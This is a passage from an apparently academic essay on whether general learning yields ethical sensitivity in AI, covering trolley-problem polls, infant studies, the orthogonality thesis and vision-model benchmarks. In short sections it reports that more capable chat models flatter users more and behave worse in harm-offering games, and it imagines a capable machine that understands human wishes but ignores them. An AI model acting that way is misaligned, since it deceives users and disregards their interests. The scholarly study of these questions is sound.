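| Beckon | Beckons a large man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley | 60–70% no | Mostly falls, as in Footbridge |

Some psychologists explain Footbridge as a gut reaction against killing someone with one's own muscles. That doesn't explain why students object to Beckon, where the agent stands at a distance and only gestures. Nor can they be objecting to the gesture, since they approve of Wave. Railton suggests that students are asking themselves what kind of person would do such a thing. When he asked how they would feel on meeting the victim's family, they mostly expected guilt in Switch, Loop and Wave, but shame in Footbridge and Beckon. Shame suggests that they think others would see a flaw in their character. Gruesomeness alone doesn't make students distrust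 an agent. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton said that they approve in variants where someone must inflict a grisly death to stop a terrorist, and would trust the agent more.

Students' views on self-driving cars are a further hint. Most students have always accepted a rule that a car should swerve to save five pedestrians even if swerving kills one bystander. Support for a rule that sacrifices the car's passenger instead of a bystander rose from 35% to 65% over the years. Railton thinks students stopped imagining the car as a person, so they no longer had a character to assess and saw no reason to favour the passenger.

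The main table can be explained more simply by whether the agent uses the man's body to stop the trolley, as in Footbridge and Beckon, or causes his death as a side effect, as in Switch and Wave. Only Loop breaks this pattern, and Railton acknowledges in a note that the order of the cases may influence people's verdicts on it. The trust answers do not show which explanation is right, because students may first decide that the act is wrong and then distrust whoever did it. About as many students lose trust in the Footbridge roommate as condemn the push, which either account would predict.

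Railton calls the polls "suggestive only", and that seems right. Students were not randomly assigned to cases, and they could see the class's overall results on a screen, which may have affected later answers. They were also taking an ethics course that discussed these problems. Railton also cites controlled studies in which people's impression of the agent seems to affect their judgment of the act, and these are better evidence for his hypothesis than the polls.

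### Do infants prefer helpers?

A large replication has cast doubt on the claim that infants evaluate how people treat third parties. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it back down. The ManyBabies consortium later ran a standardised version of the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that the researchers tested 1,018 infants and kept 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months, for analysis. Of those who saw the helping and hindering, 49.34% preferred the helper, about what would be expected by chance.

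The wider literature supports the claim more strongly. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis of 181 results from 4,036 children up to 32 months old, estimates the preference for kind or fair agents at 64% (95% confidence interval 61 to 68%). But the larger studies found smaller effects, so the true figure may well be lower. Overall, the evidence suggests a modest preference that does not appear reliably in the first year in the set-up that made it famous.

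How infants respond to someone who both helps and hinders matters more for Railton's view, because experience is supposed to calibrate default trust. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) tested this online by showing 141 infants filmed puppet shows in which one puppet drops a ball and another returns it or takes it away. Infants looked longer at puppets who always helped than at puppets who always hindered. When a puppet acted one way four times and then the other way once, only one of the planned analyses showed a preference for the more helpful puppet, and the infants did not seem to find the change surprising. When the exception came first, the infants showed no sign of a preference. Infants who kept a running tally would probably still have preferred the more helpful puppet despite one exception in five.

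Toddlers do better. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 16-month-olds looked more at, and touched, the character who had helped the one who needed more help. They did so both when one character's task was harder and when the tasks were equal but one character was weaker. This requires weighing a third party's need, which is close to what Railton describes.

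It is also uncertain what infants infer from seeing someone help. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* proposes that they may take helping as a sign that the helper cares about this particular recipient. An infant who sees Anna help Ben might instead conclude that Anna is kind, and only this inference looks much like a judgement of character. She should then expect Anna to help a stranger too, whereas she need not if she concludes only that Anna is fond of Ben. Several studies have found that infants carry expectations over to new recipients, so the question remains open.

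These findings weaken Railton's position less than they weaken theories of an inborn moral sense, because a capacity that children build from experience should be less reliable at eight months than at sixteen. However, Railton also claimed that infants start evaluating third parties "surprisingly early", and the evidence for that is now weaker than it was in 2020.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

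Suppose the developmental story is right in every detail, and prediction does teach a learner what other people want. A swindler knows that too. An insurance seller, say, has an elderly client. Honest advice earns the seller 4 and benefits the client by 6, while a worthless policy earns the seller 10 and costs the client 30. If the seller gives the client's interests a weight λ relative to the seller's own, the options are worth:

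honest advice: 4 + 6λ

worthless policy: 10 − 30λ

The seller cheats whenever λ is below 1/6. Better prediction makes the estimates of 6 and 30 more accurate, but it does not change λ. Sellers with λ = 0 and λ = 1 can have the same model of the client.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any degree of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His stock example is a superintelligent machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts the thesis more cautiously, saying that training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Burr and Keeling, in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, borrow an example from other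 researchers that illustrates this, although they use it to make a point about learning. Someone who has worked out how a video game operates can almost at once use the same understanding to pursue a different goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or dying as quickly as possible.

Several writers reject the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence involves values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true, but those needs may not include the welfare of others. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that we could count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence. A swindler would then be less intelligent by definition, but just as able to swindle people. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) argues that its tests of AI models, which are based on science-fiction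 plots, challenge the thesis by showing that common sense arrives with general intelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly cites the moral understanding of language models against the assumption that a superintelligent agent would have only a primitive grasp of morality. Both are good answers to the fear that a machine would misunderstand what people want, but they don't address the fear that it would understand this perfectly well and give it no weight.

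There is some direct evidence that moral knowledge can rise with general capability while good behaviour does not. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of a dozen ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether the more capable models also did better on tests of ethics. More capable models were better at recognising everyday moral considerations, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But capability correlated negatively with good conduct in a set of text adventure games that offer chances to do harm (−0.50), and with avoiding telling users what they want to hear (−0.67). These are 2024 models, and their conduct in the games did not differ much. Ren and colleagues also warn that other tests of conduct might turn out differently.

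Railton can accept that a brilliant and indifferent machine is possible. He never claimed that modelling was enough, and he writes that an artificial system must also "accord intrinsic weight" to the goals it attributes to others. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he compared moral competence to competence in a language, which does not make people speak truthfully. His claim is about which capacities tend to develop together in a learner that grows up among others.

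Railton's more ambitious reply is that exploiting a community is different from sustaining one. He grants that Machiavellian people can be clever and successful, but says they live off the trust that others maintain. In experimental games that test trust, they tend to choose the "economically rational" strategy, which is not the predominant disposition in any known human community. He imagines self-driving cars that share their driving data, and others that each keep it for strategic advantage. The first group would learn to drive safely much faster. If the aim of artificial intelligence is to build up knowledge, he argues, cooperative systems will do it better.

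Suppose the insurance seller cares nothing for clients (λ = 0), but an honestly treated client returns each time with probability q and a cheated one never does. Honest dealing is then worth 4 + 4q + 4q² + … = 4/(1 − q), which at least matches the 10 from cheating when q is 0.6 or more. So a capable learner can discover cooperation without any concern for others, as Railton says. It can also discover when to stop cooperating, for example when a client is about to move abroad. Railton speculates that people would be worth more to superintelligent machines "as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder". That depends on how much people could still contribute, and the argument about communities does not show that machines would need humans in theirs.

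Railton's best answer is probably to appeal to the learner's priors. He would start with a learner already disposed to trust and cooperate, rather than a bare predictor, and he cites research suggesting that people by default give some weight to others' interests for their own sake. In the example, λ is above zero from the beginning, and experience teaches the learner whose interests are at stake and how. The plan is coherent, and the orthogonality thesis does not count against it. But the concern for others then comes from the starting disposition and whatever maintains it, so general learning explains how a system could detect ethically relevant features better than it explains why the system would respond to them.

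### Is reading like growing up?

Language models, the learners that people have actually built on a large scale, learn by prediction, much as Railton's infant does. To predict the next line of a story, it helps to track what the characters want and what they wrongly believe. Text also comes from millions of points of view, so little in its training would lead a model to centre its picture of the world on itself.

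In other respects the resemblance is poor. Burr and Keeling say that human moral concepts grow out of innate tendencies to evaluate, such as a dislike of unfairness that other primates share, and out of an intuitive psychology of intention and foresight. People also use their peers' emotional reactions to judge quickly whether they have behaved acceptably. A model learning to predict text has no peers, helps no one and is never let down. A fraudster's letter is as good a training example as an honest one, because the model's task is to continue either in the style in which it began. Default trust has no obvious counterpart in this training, since the model does not rely on the writer for anything.

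Developers usually follow this with further training, in which the model produces answers and receives a higher reward for those that people prefer. This is somewhat like learning from the reactions of peers, but it teaches a model to please its judges, whereas the children Railton describes were impressive because they refused to go along with the teacher. He suggests that machines could learn through more participation, as apprentices and partners in shared tasks. He also imagines cars learning to negotiate a crowded car park at holiday time by reading other drivers' intentions. In the abstract for Railton (2022), in *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, he still treats it as a question whether the methods that succeeded at games and translation would also succeed at cooperation and at identifying moral issues.

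However a system learns, what it learns depends on its sample. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton recalled that when he was growing up, heterosexual people could believe all kinds of things about gay people because they knew so few who were open about it. They were learning from bad data, and their views changed when they discovered that many of their friends and colleagues were gay. A system that learns from text is also limited because it receives only what a writer thought worth mentioning, whereas a child in the classroom has to see for herself that the pencil is sharp and that her neighbour is flinching.

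## Can a network represent what a scene means?

A child who looks up from her desk can understand a scene at several levels. She sees objects, such as a pencil and two pupils, and knows she is in a classroom. She sees which pupil is jabbing the other, and may work out why, for instance because the substitute teacher ordered it. A system can represent some of these levels and miss others, so we need separate evidence for each.

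If the photographer crops out the bus and the van, the two versions of the gripped child differ at only one level:

| Level | Question | Abduction | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | What is there? | An adult and a child | An adult and a child |
| Place | Where is it, and what can people do there? | A pavement beside a road | A pavement beside a road |
| Roles | Who does what to whom? | The adult drags the child | The adult drags the child |
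| Purpose | Why? | To get the child into a van | To get the child away from a bus |

The verdict here depends on purpose, but the other levels still matter. If a stranger is dragging the child and the mother is dragging the stranger away, an observer who confuses the two adults will condemn the wrong one. An observer also has to infer purpose from clues at the other levels, such as the position of the bus, the direction of the pull and what happened a second earlier.

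### Rooms and where people can walk in them

The evidence is good for places. In *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) showed 15 volunteers 48 photographs of indoor scenes while recording the magnetic fields from their brain activity. They also trained two eight-layer networks, one to name kinds of scene and the other to name objects.

Nobody can pair off a network's units with points in a brain, so the researchers compared patterns of similarity instead. For every pair of images i and j, they calculated how differently a network layer responded:

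d(i, j) = 1 − r(h_i, h_j)

Here h_i is the layer's activity for image i and r is a correlation. With 48 images there are 1,128 pairs. For the brain, the researchers measured the difference between two images by how accurately a classifier could distinguish them using the magnetic signal. They then correlated the network's differences with the brain's. The correlation is high if images that are alike for the network are also alike for the brain.

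Both networks matched the volunteers' brain activity better than two older, hand-designed models. That activity also differed between small spaces, which would fit a few people, and halls that would fit hundreds, most clearly about a quarter of a second after the image appeared. When the researchers statistically removed whatever the scene network's pattern could explain, the signal for size was no longer significant. It remained significant when they did the same for each of the other models. Nobody had trained the scene network to judge size, so it had learned about size while learning to name scenes.

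Bonner and Epstein (2018), in *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, found something similar for where a person can walk. They asked people to draw the paths they would take through 50 indoor scenes, and compared the paths with activity in a brain area that responds strongly to scenes. The drawn paths explained part of the activity, and one layer of a network trained to name scenes could account for over half of that part. An ethical observer needs something close to this, since it matters whether the child could have stepped out of the way.

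However, the researchers chose these photographs of rooms for their layout, not for anything people were doing in them. Cichy and colleagues also warn that a network may match the brain's pattern without producing it in the same way.

### A shoe on the bathroom sink

A network can also match people by tracking appearance alone, because appearance and meaning usually go together. To find out which one it is tracking, researchers have to change one without changing the other, as they did in a dispute about where people look.

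A saliency model takes an image and predicts where people will look. A meaning map is a rival method that relies on human raters. Researchers cut a photograph into overlapping circular patches, and people who see only one patch at a time rate how informative or recognisable it is. The averaged ratings form the map.

In *Meaning maps and saliency models based on deep convolutional neural networks*, Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2021) recorded the gaze of 20 students looking at 36 scenes. The best predictor was DeepGaze II, a saliency model that uses features from an object-recognition network and was trained on records of human gaze. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.83 with the students' gaze, compared with 0.77 for meaning maps. The researchers then used versions of the scenes in which one object was out of place, such as a shoe on a bathroom sink in place of a hairbrush.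 The students looked at the shoe more than at the hairbrush, but neither DeepGaze II nor the meaning maps gave that spot significantly more weight. Pedziwiatr and colleagues concluded that both methods track visual features that usually accompany meaning.

John Henderson, who developed meaning maps with Taylor Hayes, rejected this conclusion. In *Meaning maps detect the removal of local semantic scene content*, Hayes and Henderson (2022) tested it by making one patch in each of 40 scenes unrecognisable, with a distortion designed to preserve the patch's basic visual properties. If raters had been responding only to visual features, their ratings should not have fallen, but the meaning maps' values for the distorted patches fell by about 1.5 standard deviations. The values from DeepGaze II and two other deep saliency models rose slightly.

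Both experiments are convincing because they concern different kinds of meaning. Someone who sees only a small patch can recognise a shoe but can't know that it is on a sink. Meaning maps therefore capture what is recognisable in one spot and miss meaning that depends on the rest of the scene. A follow-up, *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*, found that "contextualized" maps, whose raters saw the whole scene, also failed to predict how people look at misplaced objects.

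The saliency models did badly on both kinds of meaning. Their output rose for distorted patches, which shows that they were not tracking meaning. The rise may still be a correct prediction of where people look, since people might well stare at a strange swirl, but Hayes and Henderson did not record anyone's gaze. In ordinary scenes, the models can appear to track meaning. *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features* reports that the output of the same three models is associated with rated meaning in unaltered photographs.

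The example of the gripped child depends on the kind of meaning that all these methods missed. A hand around a small arm is equally recognisable in both versions, but its meaning depends on what is happening around it. However, these saliency models learned only to predict gaze, so their failure does not show that a network trained to describe scenes would also fail.

### Captions that predict the visual brain

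Descriptions of scenes contain more than lists of objects, and they predict brain activity surprisingly well. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Other people had written five captions for each photograph. The researchers fed these captions to a language model and took its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent a text. The model received only the captions, but its embeddings predicted activity across much of the visual system.

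Part of the match comes from how the words combine. Embeddings of full captions predicted brain activity far better than embeddings of the object names alone, and better than the average of the caption's words embedded one at a time. The researchers then trained new networks to produce the caption embedding directly from the photograph. With only 48,000 training images, these networks matched the brain better than nearly all of 13 established vision models, some of which had learned from hundreds of millions.

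The results from Doerig and colleagues do not establish that the visual brain and the language model both represent who does what to whom. When the researchers scrambled the word order of the captions, the embeddings hardly changed (the correlation with the originals was 0.91). The model may ignore word order, in which case "the adult drags the child" and "the child drags the adult" would have almost the same embedding. Alternatively, as the researchers suggest, the model may be able to reconstruct the original sentence, because a jumble of "car", "driving" and "dirt road" has only one sensible reading. Simple captions cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a better test would use captions that still make sense with the roles reversed.

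Later work leaves the point open. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) compared the human captions with captions written by five vision-language models for 906 of the photographs. The human captions, which averaged 11 words, predicted brain activity worst. Machine captions of about 30 words, which mention details such as the colours of a freight train, predicted it best. The best caption embeddings did only slightly worse than features computed from the images. The match with brain activity was strongest in the middle layers of the language models, shortly after the point where sentence structure is thought to emerge, which hints that structure matters. But richer description of objects and settings could explain much of the improvement, and the study looked only at brain areas that respond to faces, bodies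 and places.

### Who does what to whom

Tests of image-text models address roles more directly. The best-known early one is Winoground, from 2022, which has 400 examples according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Each consists of two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, so that a model has to tell a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog. The model gives every image-caption pair a score s for how well they match. It gets full credit, called the group score, only if both correct pairs beat both wrong ones:

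min(s₁₁, s₂₂) > max(s₁₂, s₂₁)

A model that assigned scores at random would succeed one time in six (16.7%), because only one of the six ways to choose the top two of four scores is right. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that CLIP, an influential early model that matches images with captions, succeeded 8.75% of the time. It did worse than chance partly because it often gave the same image the higher score for both captions.

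*Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports that on ARO, another early benchmark, a model called BLIP preferred "the grass is eating the horse" to the correct caption with 81% confidence. However, SugarCrepe's designers found that some of ARO's wrong captions were so odd that a model could reject them without looking at the image, so their later test used wrong captions that read naturally.

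Models have improved a great deal since then. The same 2026 paper reports a Winoground group score of 66.0 for an open model, and *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports 69.75 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's score rises to 91.38 on a looser measure, which requires only that the two correct pairs have a higher total than the two wrong pairs. This suggests that the model has more of the relevant information than its group score shows. It does not show that the model does better than people, because their estimated score of 85.5 is on the stricter group measure, and guessing succeeds half the time on the looser one.

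Recent models are very good at identifying who is acting on whom in simple images. For *ROLECUE*, Abtahi and Maksud (2026) generated 192 images in which a person in red drags, lifts, bandages or otherwise acts on a person in blue, or the reverse. Eight vision-language models correctly named the person performing the action in 91.7 to 100% of the images.

Nearly all the mistakes involved chasing. One model, InternVL3.5-8B, identified the chaser in only one of 16 images. In a still image, two people running in the same direction may be chaser and chased, or they may be running for the same train. Whether one is chasing the other depends partly on what each is trying to do.

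Some smaller models did poorly when they had to compare an image with a sentence. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99% of the time about the images and always right about who was acting in a set of Japanese sentences, but it was only 63.3% accurate at judging whether such a sentence matched an image, where guessing would give 50%. A larger model from the same family was almost perfect. Part of the problem was a tendency to answer yes. InternVL3.5-8B accepted about 90% of the wrong sentences in one Japanese condition, and adjusting the threshold for a "yes" raised its accuracy there from 54.5% to 87.8%.

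Real footage is much harder for models. For *A3Bench*, Baker, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected 2,683 short clips, most of them showing aggression, from sources including social media and existing collections of crime and fight videos. They asked 17 models and model variants multiple-choice questions about who was the aggressor, the victim or only a bystander. The best model answered 46.96% correctly, while people answered 83.5% of a sample correctly. Accuracy averaged 44% on questions about a single fact, such as the action or one person's role, but only 27% on questions that required identifying the aggressor, the action and the victim together.

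The mistakes matter ethically because the models often attribute wrongdoing to people who have done none. On average, they labelled 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders as aggressors. In a separate test of four of the stronger models, most recognised inappropriate behaviour in 78 to 90% of the aggressive clips but were right about at most 60% of the harmless ones. A system with this bias would probably mistake the rescue for an assault, because the rescue also involves force, struggling and a distressed child.

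Most of these models were small, and the only closed one was GPT-5.1, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. They do show that a model that succeeds with two people in coloured shirts may not succeed with a crowd.

Even a perfect score on the role questions would not settle the case on the pavement. When annotators disagreed about roles, they asked who had initiated the aggressive action and who had received it. By that rule, an adult who yanks a child out of the road could count as the aggressor. *ROLECUE* does not test for purpose either. A proper test would use pairs of clips that share the same objects, setting and roles and differ only in the evidence about why someone acted.

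### Three arguments that there is no meaning at all

Several philosophers and linguists have argued that systems of this general kind could have no grasp of meaning, however good their answers were. Their objection would apply even to a network that passed that test too.

John Searle made the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room while people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in an English rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so the program doesn't give it understanding either.

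Critics reply that the whole system, including the rulebook, may understand Chinese even if the man inside doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His answer fails if a person could carry out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself, and the two sides have different intuitions about whether that is possible.

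Others propose connecting the room to a camera. Searle replies that the camera would only deliver more symbols. This reply applies directly to vision-language models, which receive a photograph as a list of numbers. It applies equally to a model that always mistakes victims for aggressors and to one that never does, so a model's performance neither supports nor refutes Searle's argument.

Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asks how symbols could come to mean anything. Someone who tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would go from one meaningless string to another forever. Harnad proposes grounding some basic symbols in the ability to pick out things through the senses, and building other symbols from them. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. Harnad suggests neural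 networks as a way to learn this sensory ability, so his argument is against symbols with no connection to the world, not against networks as such.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the problem for language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

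Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of things speakers want to achieve by using them. A system that learns only from expressions receives examples from E but none from I, so they argue that it cannot learn M.

The story's claim about performance no longer holds up. Language models now give sensible advice about bears, perhaps because they learn from the writing of millions of people rather than from two islanders' chat. The story's point about meaning does not depend on performance, but Bender and Koller apply it only to systems that learn from form alone. They accept that a system could learn meaning from other data to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Photographs might therefore help a system learn what "bus" means without helping it much to understand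 why someone mentions a bus.

### Meaning from connections, meaning from history

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Rescue", for example, is connected with danger, prevented harm and gratitude. People also understand terms that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine". If a language model's internal states are related to one another in the right ways, they may capture part of what words mean.

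The findings on captions fit this view. Doerig and colleagues relied largely on comparing similarities, as Cichy and colleagues did, so they were testing whether a model and a brain organise scenes in the same way. We would expect a shared organisation if both had learned similar conceptual roles.

But a system can connect all its concepts correctly and still apply them to the wrong things, because the connections don't determine which concept fits a particular person. It might represent abductors as dangerous and rescuers as deserving thanks, but still classify the rescuer on the pavement as an abductor.

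In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A state's function comes from its history. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is why hearts evolved. Training can play a similar role to evolution. If a network developed a state because carrying information about buses reduced its errors, then carrying that information is the state's function.

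Mollo and Millière argue that a system that learns only from text can meet this condition, especially if its developers later reward factually accurate answers. They argue that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting it. Their account gives Harding's requirement a basis, because a state with a function can fail to perform it and so misrepresent.

However, a training history may not settle what an internal state's function is. The network that learned to recognise rescues by the traffic in its training photographs has a state that becomes active whenever there are vehicles. This state reduced errors because vehicles appeared with rescues. If its function is to detect rescues, it misrepresents an abduction beside a main road. If its function is to detect vehicles, it represents that scene correctly, and the mistake comes later, when the network treats vehicles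 as proof of a rescue. Either way, the network classifies the scene wrongly. A theory of meaning can help locate the mistake, but to prevent it, engineers have to include rescues without traffic and abductions with traffic in the training photographs.

### How much of this does an ethical distinction need?

To tell from a photograph or video whether an adult gripping a child is abducting the child or rescuing them from a bus, a system must reliably detect the relevant facts and connect the right concepts. A system that has learned a lot about rescues may still fail to detect the bus. Another may detect the bus, the child and the grip but not connect them to the harm that the adult is preventing.

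A model has less to work out from a written report than from a video. If a witness writes that a man pulled a girl out of the path of a bus, the witness has already picked out the relevant facts from the scene and worked out what the man was doing. A language model can rely on the witness's words to refer to the right things, and use what it knows about buses and children to reach a verdict. Good performance on written cases is therefore weak evidence that a model could interpret the same events on video.

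Making the distinction does not seem to require the understanding that Searle says programs lack. Two systems could both detect the danger and the adult's purpose, and both change their verdicts when those facts change. They would then sort every scene the same way, even if only one had such understanding. Both would satisfy Railton's definition of ethical sensitivity, which concerns detecting and responding. Searle's kind of understanding might still matter to whether a system really judges scenes or only sorts them.

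When a system learns about a case through someone's words, it needs to grasp communicative intent in Bender and Koller's sense. An abductor might claim to be a relative taking the child home, and a system that cannot tell a sincere explanation from a cover story will misjudge the case. The adult's purpose in gripping the child is a different kind of intention, and nobody states it in a silent video. The video can show the approaching bus, but the system must still infer the adult's purpose from what it has learned about why people grab children.

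## Can a network represent the emotional significance of a scene?

Anyone who watches the silent video of the gripped child will probably feel alarmed before working out why the adult is pulling. The alarm is useful because it often means something in the scene matters a great deal to somebody. A network that could represent how scenes affect people's feelings would have part of what it needs to notice ethically relevant features such as pain and fear.

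A scene's emotional significance can be what the people in it feel, such as a child's terror, or what it makes a viewer feel. Most experiments measure the viewer's feelings, because researchers can ask viewers to rate them. They usually ask about valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a picture is) and arousal (how stirring it is). Photographs of a funeral and a snarling dog might both be unpleasant, but the one of the dog is more stirring. A network can carry information about such ratings without feeling anything, though whether it would have to feel in order to judge is a separate question.

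### Units that prefer unpleasant pictures

Much of this research goes back to EmoNet, which Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*. They adapted AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, to sort images by emotion. EmoNet could distinguish 11 kinds of emotion. Tests on more than 25,000 images and films suggested that an image's content is enough to predict the category and valence of people's emotional ratings.

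EmoNet learned from emotion labels, but *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2024) looked for sensitivity to emotion in VGG-16, a network that had learned only to recognise objects, from 1.2 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers slides a set of small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The researchers averaged each filter's responses over all positions and treated the filter as a single unit.

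They showed the network two sets of pictures that psychologists use to evoke emotion, the International Affective Picture System (IAPS) and the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS). People had already rated every picture's valence from 1 to 9. The researchers classed pictures rated below about 4.3 as unpleasant, those above about 6.0 as pleasant and those in between as neutral. This gave them 1,027 usable pictures from IAPS and 1,110 from NAPS. They converted the pictures to greyscale so that colour could not be a cue.

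To find out which category a unit preferred, they calculated a score for each one. For unpleasant pictures it was

d′ = [x̄_unpleasant − (x̄_pleasant + x̄_neutral)/2] / s

where each x̄ is the unit's mean response to a category and s measures how much its responses vary. A unit prefers the category with the highest score. Every unit will prefer something, if only by chance, so the researchers discarded the 20% of units with the weakest preferences. They called a unit emotion-selective only if it preferred the same category in both picture sets. More units passed than chance would predict in every layer, and preferences were stronger in deeper layers.

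An untrained version of the same network, with random weights, had weak preferences that did not grow with depth. It also had fewer emotion-selective units from the fifth layer onwards. Much of the sensitivity therefore came from learning to name objects. This is not surprising, because a network that can tell a snake from a kitten already has much of the information needed to predict which one people would rather look at.

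Liu and colleagues then tested whether these units mattered for recognising emotion. They replaced the network's last layer with a new one that had two outputs, such as "unpleasant" and "not unpleasant", and trained only that layer. They measured its performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of pictures the network labels unpleasant that really are unpleasant, and R is the share of unpleasant pictures that the network finds. The researchers silenced the selective units in one layer at a time by setting their output to zero, or amplified them by multiplying their output. The table gives the largest change they found in any layer.

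| Picture set | Category to recognise | Intact network | Units silenced | Units amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| IAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| IAPS | Unpleasant | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| NAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| NAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| NAPS | Unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference, and AlexNet gave similar results. The new layer relied on the selective units.

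However, the drop from 0.62 to 0.13 probably exaggerates how much information those units held. About a third of the IAPS pictures are unpleasant, so labelling each picture by coin toss would score about 0.40. A score of 0.13 means the damaged network missed most of the unpleasant pictures. The new layer had learned its weights while the selective units were active, and without them it apparently labelled almost every picture "not unpleasant". A layer retrained on the remaining units might have done better.

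The researchers also added the layer that relied on these units, which the network had previously used only to name objects. The experiment therefore shows that information about emotion was available, but not that the original network used it as such. It is also uncertain whether the units respond to emotion itself. Simple image statistics could not separate the emotional categories, and a preliminary analysis found that the units responded more to a picture's emotional category than to the kind of object it showed. But Liu and colleagues say the influence of faces and living things is harder to determine.

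### Predicting feelings from vision alone

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, carried out a much larger survey of 180 vision networks, 160 of which they count as purely visual. They call these networks "affectless" because they have no body and no feelings. Their main test used 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and landscapes, which 822 people had rated for valence and arousal and another 751 had rated for beauty.

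For every layer of every network, the researchers fitted a linear decoder to the average ratings of 899 photographs, used it to predict the rating of one left-out photograph, and repeated this for every photograph. They then calculated the correlation r between the predicted and actual ratings and kept the layer with the highest r for each network.

Average ratings contain some noise, because a different group of people would have given slightly different ones. To estimate the noise, the researchers repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and correlated the halves' averages, with a correction for the smaller groups. This gave a reliability, r_split, which limits how well any model could do. Their score is the share of the predictable variation that a network accounts for:

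explainable variance explained = r² / r_split²

For valence, the 72 networks trained on a standard set of object photographs had an average r of 0.663, and the ratings had a reliability of 0.992. The score is r² divided by the squared reliability, so it is 0.663² / 0.992², or about 0.45. The scores were 0.51 for arousal and 0.57 for beauty. The overall average, which includes beauty ratings from a second picture set, was 0.535. The best purely visual network averaged 0.729 across the ratings and picture sets.

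The average network explained less than half of the variance in valence ratings, although the paper's subtitle refers to a majority of the variance in visually evoked feeling. Its predictions were closer to the group average than the ratings of 78% of individual people for arousal and 74% for beauty, but only 17% for valence. People agree more about valence than about arousal, so a typical person's valence ratings are harder to outperform. This weakness matters for ethics because valence is the rating most closely connected with whether something bad is happening.

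The researchers compared each of the 72 networks with an untrained copy, and the trained one always did better, so learning was responsible for much of the success. Networks trained on images without human labels did as well as those trained to name objects. The best-performing layers were nearly always close to the end of the network.

Training with language may help too. The best version of CLIP, which matches images with captions, reached 0.870. Its training captions probably included phrases such as "a beautiful sunset", so people's feelings may have been part of what it learned. Adding language to visual training still improved predictions in a fairer comparison, where models learned from the same images with or without captions. But a caption alone leaves a lot out. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) found in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual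 Aesthetics* that the best machine-written captions tested explained about 60% of the explainable variance in beauty ratings, while one CLIP model explained about 83% from the images themselves.

The researchers' decoders, trained on hundreds of human ratings, predicted people's feelings using information in the purely visual networks. None of these networks made the predictions unaided, so they may never use that information themselves.

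### Pleasant rooms and sunny streets

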